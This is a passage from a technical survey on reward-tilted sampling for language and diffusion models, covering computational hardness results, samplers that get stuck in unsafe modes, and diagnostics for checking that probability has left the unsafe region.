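Accuracy on every partial response is hard to achieve, since a trained network may be badly wrong about unusual text. If the estimates are accurate only on average, the guarantee is much weaker. With probability 1 − δ, a response drawn from the target is at most 48L(1 + ε)²/δ times rarer under the walk than under the target. For L = 100, δ = 0.01 and negligible ε, that factor is 480,000. This bound allows most of the probability to go to unsafe responses.

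The experiments used small problems with pass/fail rewards. On the a, b, c task with a trained value function, VGB stayed closer to the target than sampling without backtracking, and its advantage grew with length. On strings of matching brackets with a difficult beginning, no setting of the competing methods beat it on both accuracy and variety. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better (an error of 70 against 92) and did about equally well on the types of objects in the tests.

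In another task, the model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e". VGB produced more coherent text than the standard method, which just blocks forbidden tokens. Across these tasks, VGB generally needed more computation. The experiments also stopped VGB at the first complete response instead of running it for as long as the theorem requires. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the results.

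### From reasoning to harmlessness

The accuracy gains on reasoning tasks are weak evidence that these samplers would make responses safer. Sharpening helps with mathematics because a model's more probable answers tend to be correct. Its more probable responses aren't guaranteed to be harmless, and when the most likely response is harmful, the power distribution makes it more frequent. A reward for harmlessness would remove this problem, but the sampler would still have to converge for its probability of producing an unsafe response to match the target's.

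The causes of poor convergence carry over better because they come from writing text in order. Whether the reward scores a proof or a refusal, cutting a response late and regenerating the rest leaves the early text unchanged, weights concentrate on a few beginnings, and small errors in value estimates accumulate. The severity of these effects for harmful requests has not yet been measured.

Work on harmlessness has mostly used simpler methods. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) subtracts a multiple of a harm score from the usual reward, and uses a small calibration set to choose a multiple that keeps the average harm score within a limit. Best-of-N with this combined reward balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other tested methods that leave the model unchanged, and nearly as well as fine-tuning. Because the limit applies only to the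 average, a few responses can still be very harmful.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) addresses the finding that a higher token temperature can make safety-trained models produce more harmful answers. Its method first generates text by picking the most likely token at each step. If the text begins as a refusal, the method returns that refusal, and otherwise it starts again at high temperature. This preserves an early decision to refuse without relying on a chain to return to it, but it can't help when the most likely response is harmful.

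Sampling can also find harmful responses during training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses a learned sampler to find low-reward responses, then trains the model to make them less likely. In proof-of-concept tests, this improved the trade-off between average performance and the probability of undesirable responses.

Harmful responses can also be much rarer than mistakes in mathematics. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave its most likely response, all but one complied with fewer than 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses sampled per request, 6 to 60 times as many requests produced at least one harmful response. A sampler's gain of several points on a reasoning test may therefore be no evidence of how it affects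 failures this rare. If one response in 1,000 were harmful, a test that sampled one response to each of 500 prompts would find no harmful responses 61% of the time.

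## Rewards that make exact sampling intractable

Torpid mixing is a property of one sampler on one target, so a different method might still sample that target quickly. If a standard assumption about hard problems is true, a computational lower bound rules out every efficient method, including guidance, tempering, particle methods and methods not yet invented. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.) The usual proof is a reduction, which rewrites a problem believed to be hard as a base model and a reward, so that anyone who could sample the tilted distribution efficiently could also solve the hard problem efficiently.

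*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a one-way function f, which is quick to compute but infeasible to invert. Cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist. Suppose a base model's outputs are pairs (s, f(s)) with s random. These are easy to draw by picking s and computing f(s). If a reward then favours pairs whose second half is close to a given value, a draw from the tilted distribution reveals an s that f maps to that value, so the sampler has inverted f.

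Sampling from the tilted distribution can be hard even when a reasonably small network can represent the diffusion model's scores. Gupta and colleagues show this by encoding f(s) in fine detail that disappears at high noise levels, which makes the scores easy to approximate. Sampling from the base model then takes polynomial time, but sampling from the tilted distribution doesn't, and polynomially many particles aren't enough either. If the reward fixes m coordinates, rejection sampling takes time exponential in m. Under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, no method does much better in general.

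### Linear rewards

*Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) studies which simple rewards avoid this problem, assuming exact scores and bounded outputs. Its rewards include the tilt strength λ, so a linear reward is v·x for some vector v.

Let p_σ be the density of the noised output √(1 − σ²)X + σZ, where X comes from the base model and Z is standard Gaussian noise. The score of the linearly tilted model at noise level σ is

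v/√(1 − σ²) + ∇log p_σ(x + σ²v/√(1 − σ²)).

The program therefore evaluates the base model's score at a shifted point and adds a constant vector. The formula is exact because multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its centre. This avoids the obstacle to exact guidance for other rewards, which is having to estimate an average over possible completions.

For example, take two equally likely modes at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, and v = 0.5. The tilt multiplies the odds of the positive mode by exp(5), so that mode should receive 99.3% of the samples. A denoising pass with the shifted scores produces this share, up to discretization error.

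Exact sampling is also easy with a quadratic penalty that has the same strength in every direction. McDonald (2026) shows in *Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions* that, for the reward v·x − s|x|²/2, the best guess at the clean output is the base model's own guess at a shifted position and a lower noise level, σ/√(1 + sσ²). This holds because the reward has the same form as the evidence from a noisy observation of the whole output. A sampler can therefore start with its state at v/√(s(1 + s)) and its noise level at 1/√(1 + s) (0.5 when s = 3), then run the ordinary denoising pass.

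### A single penalised direction

The problem becomes intractable when the penalty applies to only one direction. Moitra and colleagues prove this with the partition problem, which asks whether a list of d whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. For example, the list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 splits into 3 + 2 and 2 + 1 + 1 + 1, which both equal 5. Nobody knows an efficient method for long lists of very large numbers.

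The reduction works as follows.

1. Write the list as a vector w. Describe a split by a vector x of +1s and −1s, so that an equal split is one with w·x = 0.
2. Let the base model choose each entry of x by a fair coin flip. Its exact scores are easy to compute because the entries are independent.
3. Set the reward to −(d + 5)(w·x)². An equal split scores 0. For any other split w·x is a non-zero whole number, so the reward is at most −(d + 5).
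4. Draw from the tilted distribution, round each entry to +1 or −1, and check whether the two sums are equal.

There are at most 2^d unequal splits, each with weight at most exp(−(d + 5)), so their total weight is less than 0.01. Equal splits come in pairs, because swapping the two groups gives another one, and each has weight 1. If an equal split exists, the target therefore puts at least 2/2.01, or 99.5%, of its probability on equal splits.

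The theorem holds even for a sampler with an error of 1/4 in Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other, under the best pairing. If an equal split exists, the rounded draw is still one more than 90% of the time. If none exists, the check always fails. An efficient sampler would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for the partition problem, and so for every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think it very unlikely that such algorithms exist.

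Bruna and Han (2024), in *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport*, had already shown that sampling can be intractable under quadratic rewards that penalise many directions by different amounts. They also showed that it remains intractable when narrow Gaussians replace discrete outputs. Their method works when the penalties are similar enough in strength. It turns the target into one with a stronger penalty and a noisier, smoother base, samples from it, and denoises the result.

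The hard instances for one direction need coefficients that grow exponentially with d. If the numbers in a partition problem are small, we can solve it quickly with a table of reachable sums. Moitra and colleagues therefore don't rule out a sampler whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the coefficients. They think such a sampler is unlikely to exist but leave the question open. A robot's penalty for deviating from a set speed is a negative quadratic in one direction, but its coefficients would normally be moderate, so the theorem doesn't show that sampling with this penalty is intractable.

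### Why positive quadratics are easier

Positive quadratics reward outputs for being far from zero in some direction. Moitra and colleagues give an efficient algorithm when there are only a few such directions, based on the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform. For one direction ℓ, the transform is the identity

exp((ℓ·x)²/2) = E[exp(z ℓ·x)], with z a standard Gaussian.

Multiplying both sides by p(x) turns the quadratic tilt into a mixture of linear tilts, one for each value of z. Each linear tilt is easy to sample, so the algorithm only has to choose z with probability proportional to exp(−z²/2)·Z(z), where Z(z) is the base model's average of exp(z ℓ·x).

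The algorithm lays a grid over the plausible values of z and estimates Z at each grid point. Estimating Z by averaging directly over base samples could take exponentially many draws, so the algorithm moves from z = 0 in small steps and estimates the ratio of Z between neighbouring points, using samples from the linear tilt at the previous point. It then draws z from the grid and x from the linear tilt for that z. The grid has one dimension for each of the r directions, so the running time is exponential in r but polynomial in the dimension of the output.

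The same trick fails for a negative quadratic. Writing exp(−(ℓ·x)²/2) as an average over z requires factors exp(i z ℓ·x), where i = √−1. These are generally complex numbers, so a program can't use them as probability weights for sampling.

The running time also grows with the size of the coefficients, so the easy and hard results are not a comparison of rewards of equal size. When a positive quadratic has many directions, the problem is intractable even for algorithms whose running time may grow polynomially with the size of the coefficients. The proof uses the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

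### A sampler that gets stuck on an easy target

With z as an extra variable, the obvious method is Gibbs sampling, which alternately redraws z given x and x given z. Both steps are easy, but Moitra and colleagues point out that the chain can become metastable when the base model is a mixture of two Gaussians.

With the modes again at −5 and 5, each with variance 1, and a scaled reward of x²/4, the tilt moves the modes to −10 and 10 and gives each half the probability. The Gibbs sampler draws z from a Gaussian centred at x/√2 with variance 1, then draws x from p(x) exp(zx/√2). From x = 10, z is typically about 7. Given z = 7, the chance that the next x comes from the negative mode is less than one in 10²¹. The sampler can realistically switch only after z falls near zero, so it changes modes about once in 2.2 million rounds. If the negative mode is unsafe, a run that starts there will produce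 unsafe outputs for about that many rounds.

The grid method doesn't get stuck on the same target. The distribution of z has one peak near −7 and another near 7, and a program that computes both on a grid picks each half the time. It then draws x from the matching linear tilt, so it never has to cross between the modes. The Gibbs sampler's trapping therefore comes from the method rather than the target. In general, a stuck chain is weak evidence that a target is intractable, and a developer who sees one should look for structure in the reward before giving up.

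### Replacing the KL penalty

In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra and colleagues keep the reward and change the penalty for leaving the base model. With a squared Wasserstein distance in place of KL, the objective is

E_ν[r(x)] − (1/λ) W₂²(ν, p).

The solution now moves each output y of the base model to the point x that maximises r(x) − |x − y|²/λ, instead of reweighting the outputs.

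Their one-dimensional example has equal modes at −2 and 2 with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². The KL tilt p(x) exp(r(x)) leaves 11% of the probability in the left mode. With a Wasserstein penalty of 0.15|x − y|², each base-model output y moves halfway to 2, so the left mode moves to 0 and keeps its 50% of the probability. The Wasserstein solution produces an output within 0.5 of zero 42% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the base model. If the modes were routes to the left and right of an obstacle, many of the moved routes could run into the obstacle. Unlike a KL tilt, a Wasserstein solution can produce outputs that the base model rules out.

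For a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0, the Wasserstein solution moves an unsafe output to the nearest safe one if that one is less than √λ away, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The remaining unsafe mass is the base model's probability of an output more than √λ from the safe region. The moved outputs lie on the edge of the safe region, where a small error in the check would make them unsafe.

The table compares the two penalties, assuming exact scores.

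| Reward | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Efficient | Efficient |
| Negative quadratic, one direction | Intractable if coefficients can be exponentially large | Efficient |
| Negative quadratic, equal in all directions | Efficient | Efficient |
| Convex, few directions | Efficient | Efficient |
| Positive quadratic, many directions | Intractable | Intractable |

A negative quadratic is easy under the Wasserstein penalty because finding the best x is a convex optimisation problem, which has no false optima. When the reward depends on only a few directions, a program can search a grid over them. The Wasserstein result for many positive directions is for a closely related problem that sets a fixed limit on the distance instead of penalising it.

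The KL result for convex rewards extends the Hubbard–Stratonovich idea. The algorithm bounds the reward from above with a smooth combination of m tangent planes, each of which gives a linear tilt. It samples from the mixture of these tilts and corrects the result by rejection, accepting on average at least one in every (2.7 times m) proposals. The number of planes is at most (1 + 4LR)^k, where k is the number of directions, R bounds the size of the outputs in those directions, and L bounds the reward's slope. With LR = 5, the bound is 441 planes for two directions and about 17 trillion for ten.

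### Turning a pass/fail check into a linear reward

In *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, McDonald and Bartlett (2026) apply the linear-tilt formula to discrete data written as strings of +1s and −1s. They append the result of a check to each string as one more entry, +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. A reward for passing is then linear in the longer string, whatever the check computes.

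The hardness results still apply to this approach. The model now has to learn scores that reflect how noisy strings relate to the check's result, and for a hard check those scores may be infeasible to learn or compute. The training data must also contain examples that pass the check. In the Sudoku experiments, 5% of the training grids were valid.

The shifted queries also fall far from the noisy data normally used to train the network. At σ = 0.99 the shift is about seven times v, while noised data with unit variance rarely go beyond 3 in any coordinate. McDonald and Bartlett therefore randomly rescale the coordinates during training, which exposes the network to points where the check's entry is unusually large.

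In 3,000 valid samples of 4×4 Sudoku, which has 288 valid grids, a sampler with exact scores found all 288 about equally often, while the trained network found 287 but favoured some over others. On 9×9 Sudoku, a tilt that should have produced 95% valid grids produced 87%. One version of the sampler levelled off near 60% valid grids at strong tilts, although its extra entry, which predicts validity, marked far more of them as valid. If the check were for safety, that entry would have understated how often outputs were unsafe, so a developer should run the real check on the finished output. Most samples from this version, including the invalid ones, differed from a valid grid in at most 10 of 324 bits. The tests covered Sudoku, a small physics model and handwritten digits, and none used a reward for avoiding harm.

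### How far the hardness results reach

The lower bounds concern worst cases, in which the base model almost never produces the outputs the reward favours. In a partition problem with 100 numbers and a single pair of equal splits, a base model that assigns each number by coin flip needs about 6 × 10²⁹ draws on average to find one of them. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) show that an algorithm that can use a language model only by sampling must, in the worst case, call it at least on the order of min(exp(λR), C) times. Here R is the maximum reward and C, the coverage coefficient, is the largest value of π(x)/p(x). In the two-mode example with q = 0.1 and λΔ = 5, the coverage coefficient is 9.4, which is also the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs. A reward can therefore belong to an intractable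 class and still be easy to use with a base model that often produces high-reward outputs.

A lower bound is stronger if it holds even with exact scores, but an algorithm that needs exact scores may fail with a trained network. Moitra and colleagues leave open how well their samplers would work given a network's errors away from its training data.

The theorems also apply only when the sampler must come close to the whole target. Parulekar and colleagues avoid them by accepting a weaker guarantee for annealed Langevin sampling, but it doesn't control how much probability each mode holds. A developer concerned only with safety can instead require a low probability of unsafe outputs and accept errors elsewhere. If safe outputs are common enough under the base model and a reliable check recognises them, the developer can redraw until one passes, even when an additional task reward makes the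 full target intractable. That output may do the task poorly. If safe outputs are as rare and hard to find as equal splits, this weaker requirement doesn't help, because the sampler must still find one. The developer then needs a safe output from outside the sampler, such as a command that stops the robot.

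## How to check that probability has left the unsafe region

A sampler stuck in an unsafe mode can produce output as steady as a converged sampler's, so a developer needs tests that distinguish them. The developer measures the unsafe share, the fraction of outputs that people or an independent judge label unsafe, and compares it with the target's unsafe mass, which the developer can estimate from weighted draws from the base model.

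### Testing on a target with known mode shares

Before using a sampler on a real model, a developer can test it on an artificial target, such as two Gaussians with one labelled unsafe. The target's dimension, widths and shares of probability should resemble those expected in the real problem. If the correct unsafe share is 5.7%, as in the running example, a result far from 5.7% shows that the sampler is inaccurate.

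Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié (2025), in *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets*, propose a test of this kind. The target has two modes. One holds two thirds of the probability, and each is wide in the directions where the other is narrow. They move the modes apart and raise the dimension, then record the average error in the larger mode's share and its spread over 48 repeats. Once the barrier between the modes was substantial, Langevin chains with an accept/reject step stayed where they began. Every repeat then made the same error, so the spread was zero, which could be mistaken for precision.

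Sequential Monte Carlo and parallel tempering recovered each mode's share of the probability in the easier settings, but got worse as the distance between modes and the dimension increased together. Parallel tempering got worse more slowly, but used about 20 times as much computation. A sampler that follows a noising path did best in the highest dimensions. These are best-case results, because Grenioux and colleagues tuned every method using true samples from the target, which a developer wouldn't have.

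Other recent papers also measure mode shares directly. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) uses thirteen equal modes in 20 dimensions and reports both the total variation distance between the estimated and true shares and the ratio of the largest estimated share to the smallest. *Transport along Local Annealing Paths* (2026) adds "recovery", the fraction of runs that visit every mode. On one of its targets, two methods based on trained flow networks barely reduced the error in the mode shares from that of their rough starting approximation. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions on Riemannian manifolds with training-free stochastic interpolants* (2026) estimates the larger mode's share from 4,096 samples. With that many independent samples, the standard error on a 5.7% share would be about 0.4 percentage points.

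Howard and Nüsken tested reward steering on a one-dimensional base model whose two modes held 25% and 75% of the probability, with a reward that favoured the reverse split. When they steered by the reward's gradient alone, samples moved towards the favoured mode but missed the target distribution, and when they added particle weights, the samples matched it.

*Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) warns that ordinary samplers can look misleadingly good when their initial distribution is broad enough to cover the target already. A safety test should therefore include runs that start entirely in the unsafe mode.

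### Starting runs on both sides

On the real model, the developer starts some chains from known unsafe outputs and others from known safe ones, discards the first half of each run, and compares the two groups' unsafe shares in the second half. The earlier two-state sampler, for example, has a long-run unsafe share of about 9%. In runs of 1,000 steps, chains that start unsafe spend an average of 49% of the second half in the unsafe state, while chains that start safe spend 5%. In runs of 10,000 steps, the averages are 9.2% and 9.1%.

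When the groups agree on the unsafe share, the starting point no longer matters, but the sampler may still have the wrong long-run distribution. For example, with a flat pass/fail penalty, a gradient-only Langevin sampler spends half its time in the unsafe well from either start, although the target distribution is 1.8% unsafe. The developer therefore also has to check the share the groups agree on against the weighted estimate. A policy that starts every call from fresh noise has no long chain to test, so the developer can compare its unsafe share over many calls directly with the weighted estimate.

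Standard software reports a different statistic, R̂, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains agree, even if they agree only because they all started in the same mode. In *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018), five chains started in the same mode and met a strict version of the R̂ criterion after 4,100 steps, before any had found the second mode. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) describes four chains that passed in the same way, although a tool that also used the target density indicated that they had missed 88% of the target.

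In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) compute R̂ for each pair of chains and link the pairs whose value is below a threshold such as 1.05. Separate groups of linked chains then indicate separate modes. A single group is ambiguous, because the chains may have explored the whole distribution or may all be in one mode. Starting chains at known points in both the safe and unsafe regions resolves this ambiguity. The method needs at least two chains per mode, which random starts often don't provide. With ten chains and five equally likely modes, an average of 1.3 chains would be alone in their mode.

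According to *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019), R̂ also gives little information about convergence in the tails. It is therefore a poor check on rare unsafe outputs, even when the chains mix.

### Rising reward

Average reward can rise while every run stays in its original mode. Suppose 90% of outputs are unsafe, with an average reward of 0.2, and the safe ones average 1. The overall average is 0.28. If the sampler then finds better unsafe outputs, raising their average reward to 0.6, the overall average rises to 0.64. It would also rise to 0.64 if the unsafe share fell from 90% to 45% and the average within each mode stayed the same. The developer can distinguish the two cases by recording the unsafe share and the average reward of each group.

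### Why score-based distances miss wrong shares

Two Gaussian modes of variance 1, with centres a distance a apart, show how small the Fisher divergence (the earlier comparison of slopes) can be when the shares are wrong. The sampler's distribution ρ and the target π have the same modes but different shares. Rearranging a formula from Parulekar and colleagues gives

Fisher divergence = a² · E_ρ[(P_ρ(unsafe | x) − P_π(unsafe | x))²],

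where P(unsafe | x) is the probability that a draw found at x came from the unsafe mode. Close to either centre, this probability is almost exactly 0 or 1 whatever the shares are, so the two terms cancel. They differ only in the gap between the modes, where the sampler has almost no samples.

For a = 10 and a target that is 5.7% unsafe, a sampler that never leaves the unsafe mode has a Fisher divergence of about 0.00009. A sampler that puts the correct share of probability in each mode, but whose outputs are all off by a tenth of a standard deviation, has a divergence of 0.01, about 100 times as large. Ranking the two by Fisher divergence would therefore rate the unsafe sampler as better.

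In Parulekar and colleagues' earlier example, the shifted mode should hold about exp(−a²/(2(1 + b))) of the probability, where a is the shift in each coordinate and b is 31. (The paper's formula omits the 2.) Doubling a from 20 to 40 reduces this share from 0.2% to about one in 72 billion. A sampler that gives the mode 50% therefore makes a much larger error at a = 40, but its Fisher divergence falls below 10⁻⁴⁰.

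Plain Langevin sampling provably reaches a small Fisher divergence, averaged over the run, in polynomial time, with no condition on the barriers between modes. A run can therefore pass a test based on Fisher divergence without ever changing mode.

Related measures have the same weakness. *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* (2023) describes it for the kernel Stein discrepancy, which compares samples with a target using the target's score. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that matching higher derivatives doesn't help, and that score matching, the usual way to train a diffusion model, can't detect wrong mode proportions at noise levels where the modes are separate. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the base model has the right proportion of safe outputs. *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference*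 (2025) restores some sensitivity by weighting the comparison by density, but diffusion models usually don't provide that density.

### Round trips between temperatures

For parallel tempering, the developer counts round trips. *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (2025) explains that each round trip brings the target a sample independent of the target states the same chain visited before. In a small Ising model, *Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering* found a correlation of 0.81 between round trips and effective sample size, both measured per unit of computation.

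If the hottest chain supplies independent draws from the right distribution, 100 round trips estimate a 5.7% unsafe share with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. But states can move freely between levels even if the hottest chain never visits the safe mode, as in the earlier example with healthy acceptance rates and no mode changes. The developer should therefore label each state safe or unsafe both when it leaves the hottest level and when it reaches the coldest, and count how many trips bring each kind.

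### Weights and ancestors

For particle methods, the effective sample size can be high even when the particles miss a mode, as in the earlier batch of draws that were all unsafe. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) trained flow networks that reached only two of eight modes. Their effective sample sizes were 91–97% of the maximum, even though the networks missed 78–87% of the target's probability.

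Yallup (*Quenched Ensemble Sampling*, 2026) found the same problem on a target with 90% of its probability in a narrow spike. In ten dimensions, tempered sequential Monte Carlo missed the spike, yet its effective sample size per gradient evaluation was seven times that of a method that found it. The tempered sampler's estimate of the normalising constant Z was too low by a factor of ten, as expected from a sampler that covers a tenth of the target's probability. For a reward-tilted target, base-model draws can provide a reference value for Z if safe outputs aren't too rare.

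Xu proves that comparing estimates of Z can reveal modes that the sampler never enters, but not errors in how it divides probability among the modes it does enter. In twelve tests with such errors, the comparison showed nothing missing, even when the sampler had misplaced 64% of the probability. The effective sample size did fall in those cases, so a developer needs both measures.

Resampling resets the weights, which returns the effective sample size to its maximum even if most particles are copies. The developer can detect copies by numbering the particles at the start, passing each number on to a particle's copies, and counting the distinct numbers that remain. *Variance estimation for Sequential Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2022) notes that all particles eventually descend from one ancestor if the run is long enough. In the earlier test of Power-SMC, 64 responses descended from about 14 ancestors.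 If particles can't change mode, an estimated unsafe share of 5.7% based on 14 ancestors has a standard error of at least six percentage points.

Repeating the whole run shows how much the share of probability in the unsafe region varies. On a target with two equal modes in 200 dimensions, Yallup's tempered sampler put an average of 52% of the probability in one mode over three runs, but the standard deviation was 20 points, so any single run could have been badly wrong.

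### Searching for modes the sampler missed

Xu's check searches for modes independently of the sampler by starting many optimisation runs from widely spread points. It estimates each mode's probability from its height and curvature, then assigns each of the sampler's outputs to the nearest mode. The estimated missing probability is the sum of the shortfalls in modes whose share of the outputs is below their estimated probability. On two 16-dimensional targets with 32 modes each, this estimate was within about 0.0015 of the true value and took 2.7% as much compute as training the sampler.

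The check needs the energy and its second derivatives. It takes more computation as the dimension grows, and at around 700 dimensions it takes as much as training. It was also unreliable on a cluster of 13 atoms at the temperatures where several modes mattered. If each optimisation run has a 0.001 probability of finding a mode, all of 1,024 runs will miss it 36% of the time. Xu proves that no finite number of evaluations can rule out a missed mode, because another mode can always lie far from every point tested.

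### What zero unsafe outputs can show

Suppose a developer draws 300 independent outputs and finds none unsafe. If the sampler's unsafe rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%,

so with 95% confidence the rate is below about 1%. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give the usual approximation, −log(0.05)/n, known as the rule of three because −log(0.05) is close to 3. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a two-sided interval, which gives 1.2% for the same data. To bound 20 separate kinds of failure at once, Colombi and colleagues' correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/20, and the limit for each rises to 2%.

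Putting an upper limit of one in a million on the probability of an unsafe output would take about three million draws. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as too small to estimate by plain sampling, and studies specialised estimators for them. The limit also has to account for unsafe outputs that the judge misses. If it misses half of them, the 1% limit becomes 2%.

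The calculation fails when the draws depend on one another. If the two-state sampler starts in the safe state, it has a 97% chance of producing 300 consecutive safe outputs, even though its long-run unsafe share is 9%. The table shows the limit when the 300 outputs fall into groups that each stay in one mode, assuming each group's mode is drawn independently from the distribution in question.

| Source of the 300 safe outputs | 95% upper limit on the unsafe share |
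|---|---|
| 300 independent draws | 1.0% |
| 14 ancestors | 19% |
| 3 chains | 63% |
| 1 chain | 95% |

Even independent runs don't bound the target's unsafe mass if they all start in safe modes and can't cross into unsafe ones. The 1% limit then applies only to the sampler as tested, with the same starts and settings. Changing the settings can change the results. With one prompt to one language model, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful responses at a token temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A policy that acts in the world also encounters new situations, each with its own target, so a limit from one situation doesn't apply to the next.

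### From symptoms to next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from unsafe and safe starts have different unsafe shares | The sampler rarely crosses between modes | Redraw from fresh noise, use tempering or particles, or run longer |
| Both groups agree, but on a higher share than the weighted base-model estimate | The sampler has the wrong long-run distribution | Add an accept/reject test, reduce the step size, or correct the guidance with weights |
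| The share matches the estimate but is too high | The target itself is unsafe | Improve the reward or the base model; raise λ only if the reward is correct |
| Reward rises but the unsafe share doesn't fall | Outputs are improving within the unsafe mode | Change the starting points before increasing the reward |
| Few round trips | Neighbouring temperatures overlap too little, or swaps come too often | Adjust the ladder and the time between swaps |
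| Many round trips, but none brings a safe state | The hottest chain rarely visits the safe mode | Supply fresh base-model draws, or use levels that preserve mode shares |
| High effective sample size but few ancestors | Resampling has removed most of the original particles | Use more particles and resample less often |
| High effective sample size but a low estimate of Z | The sampler has missed a mode | Search for modes and start runs in them |
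| All the known modes appear, but in the wrong shares | Sampling works within modes but not between them | Estimate each mode's probability and reweight the samples |
| No unsafe outputs at all | The rate is low, the draws are dependent, or no start reached the unsafe mode | Start from known unsafe outputs, then count independent draws |
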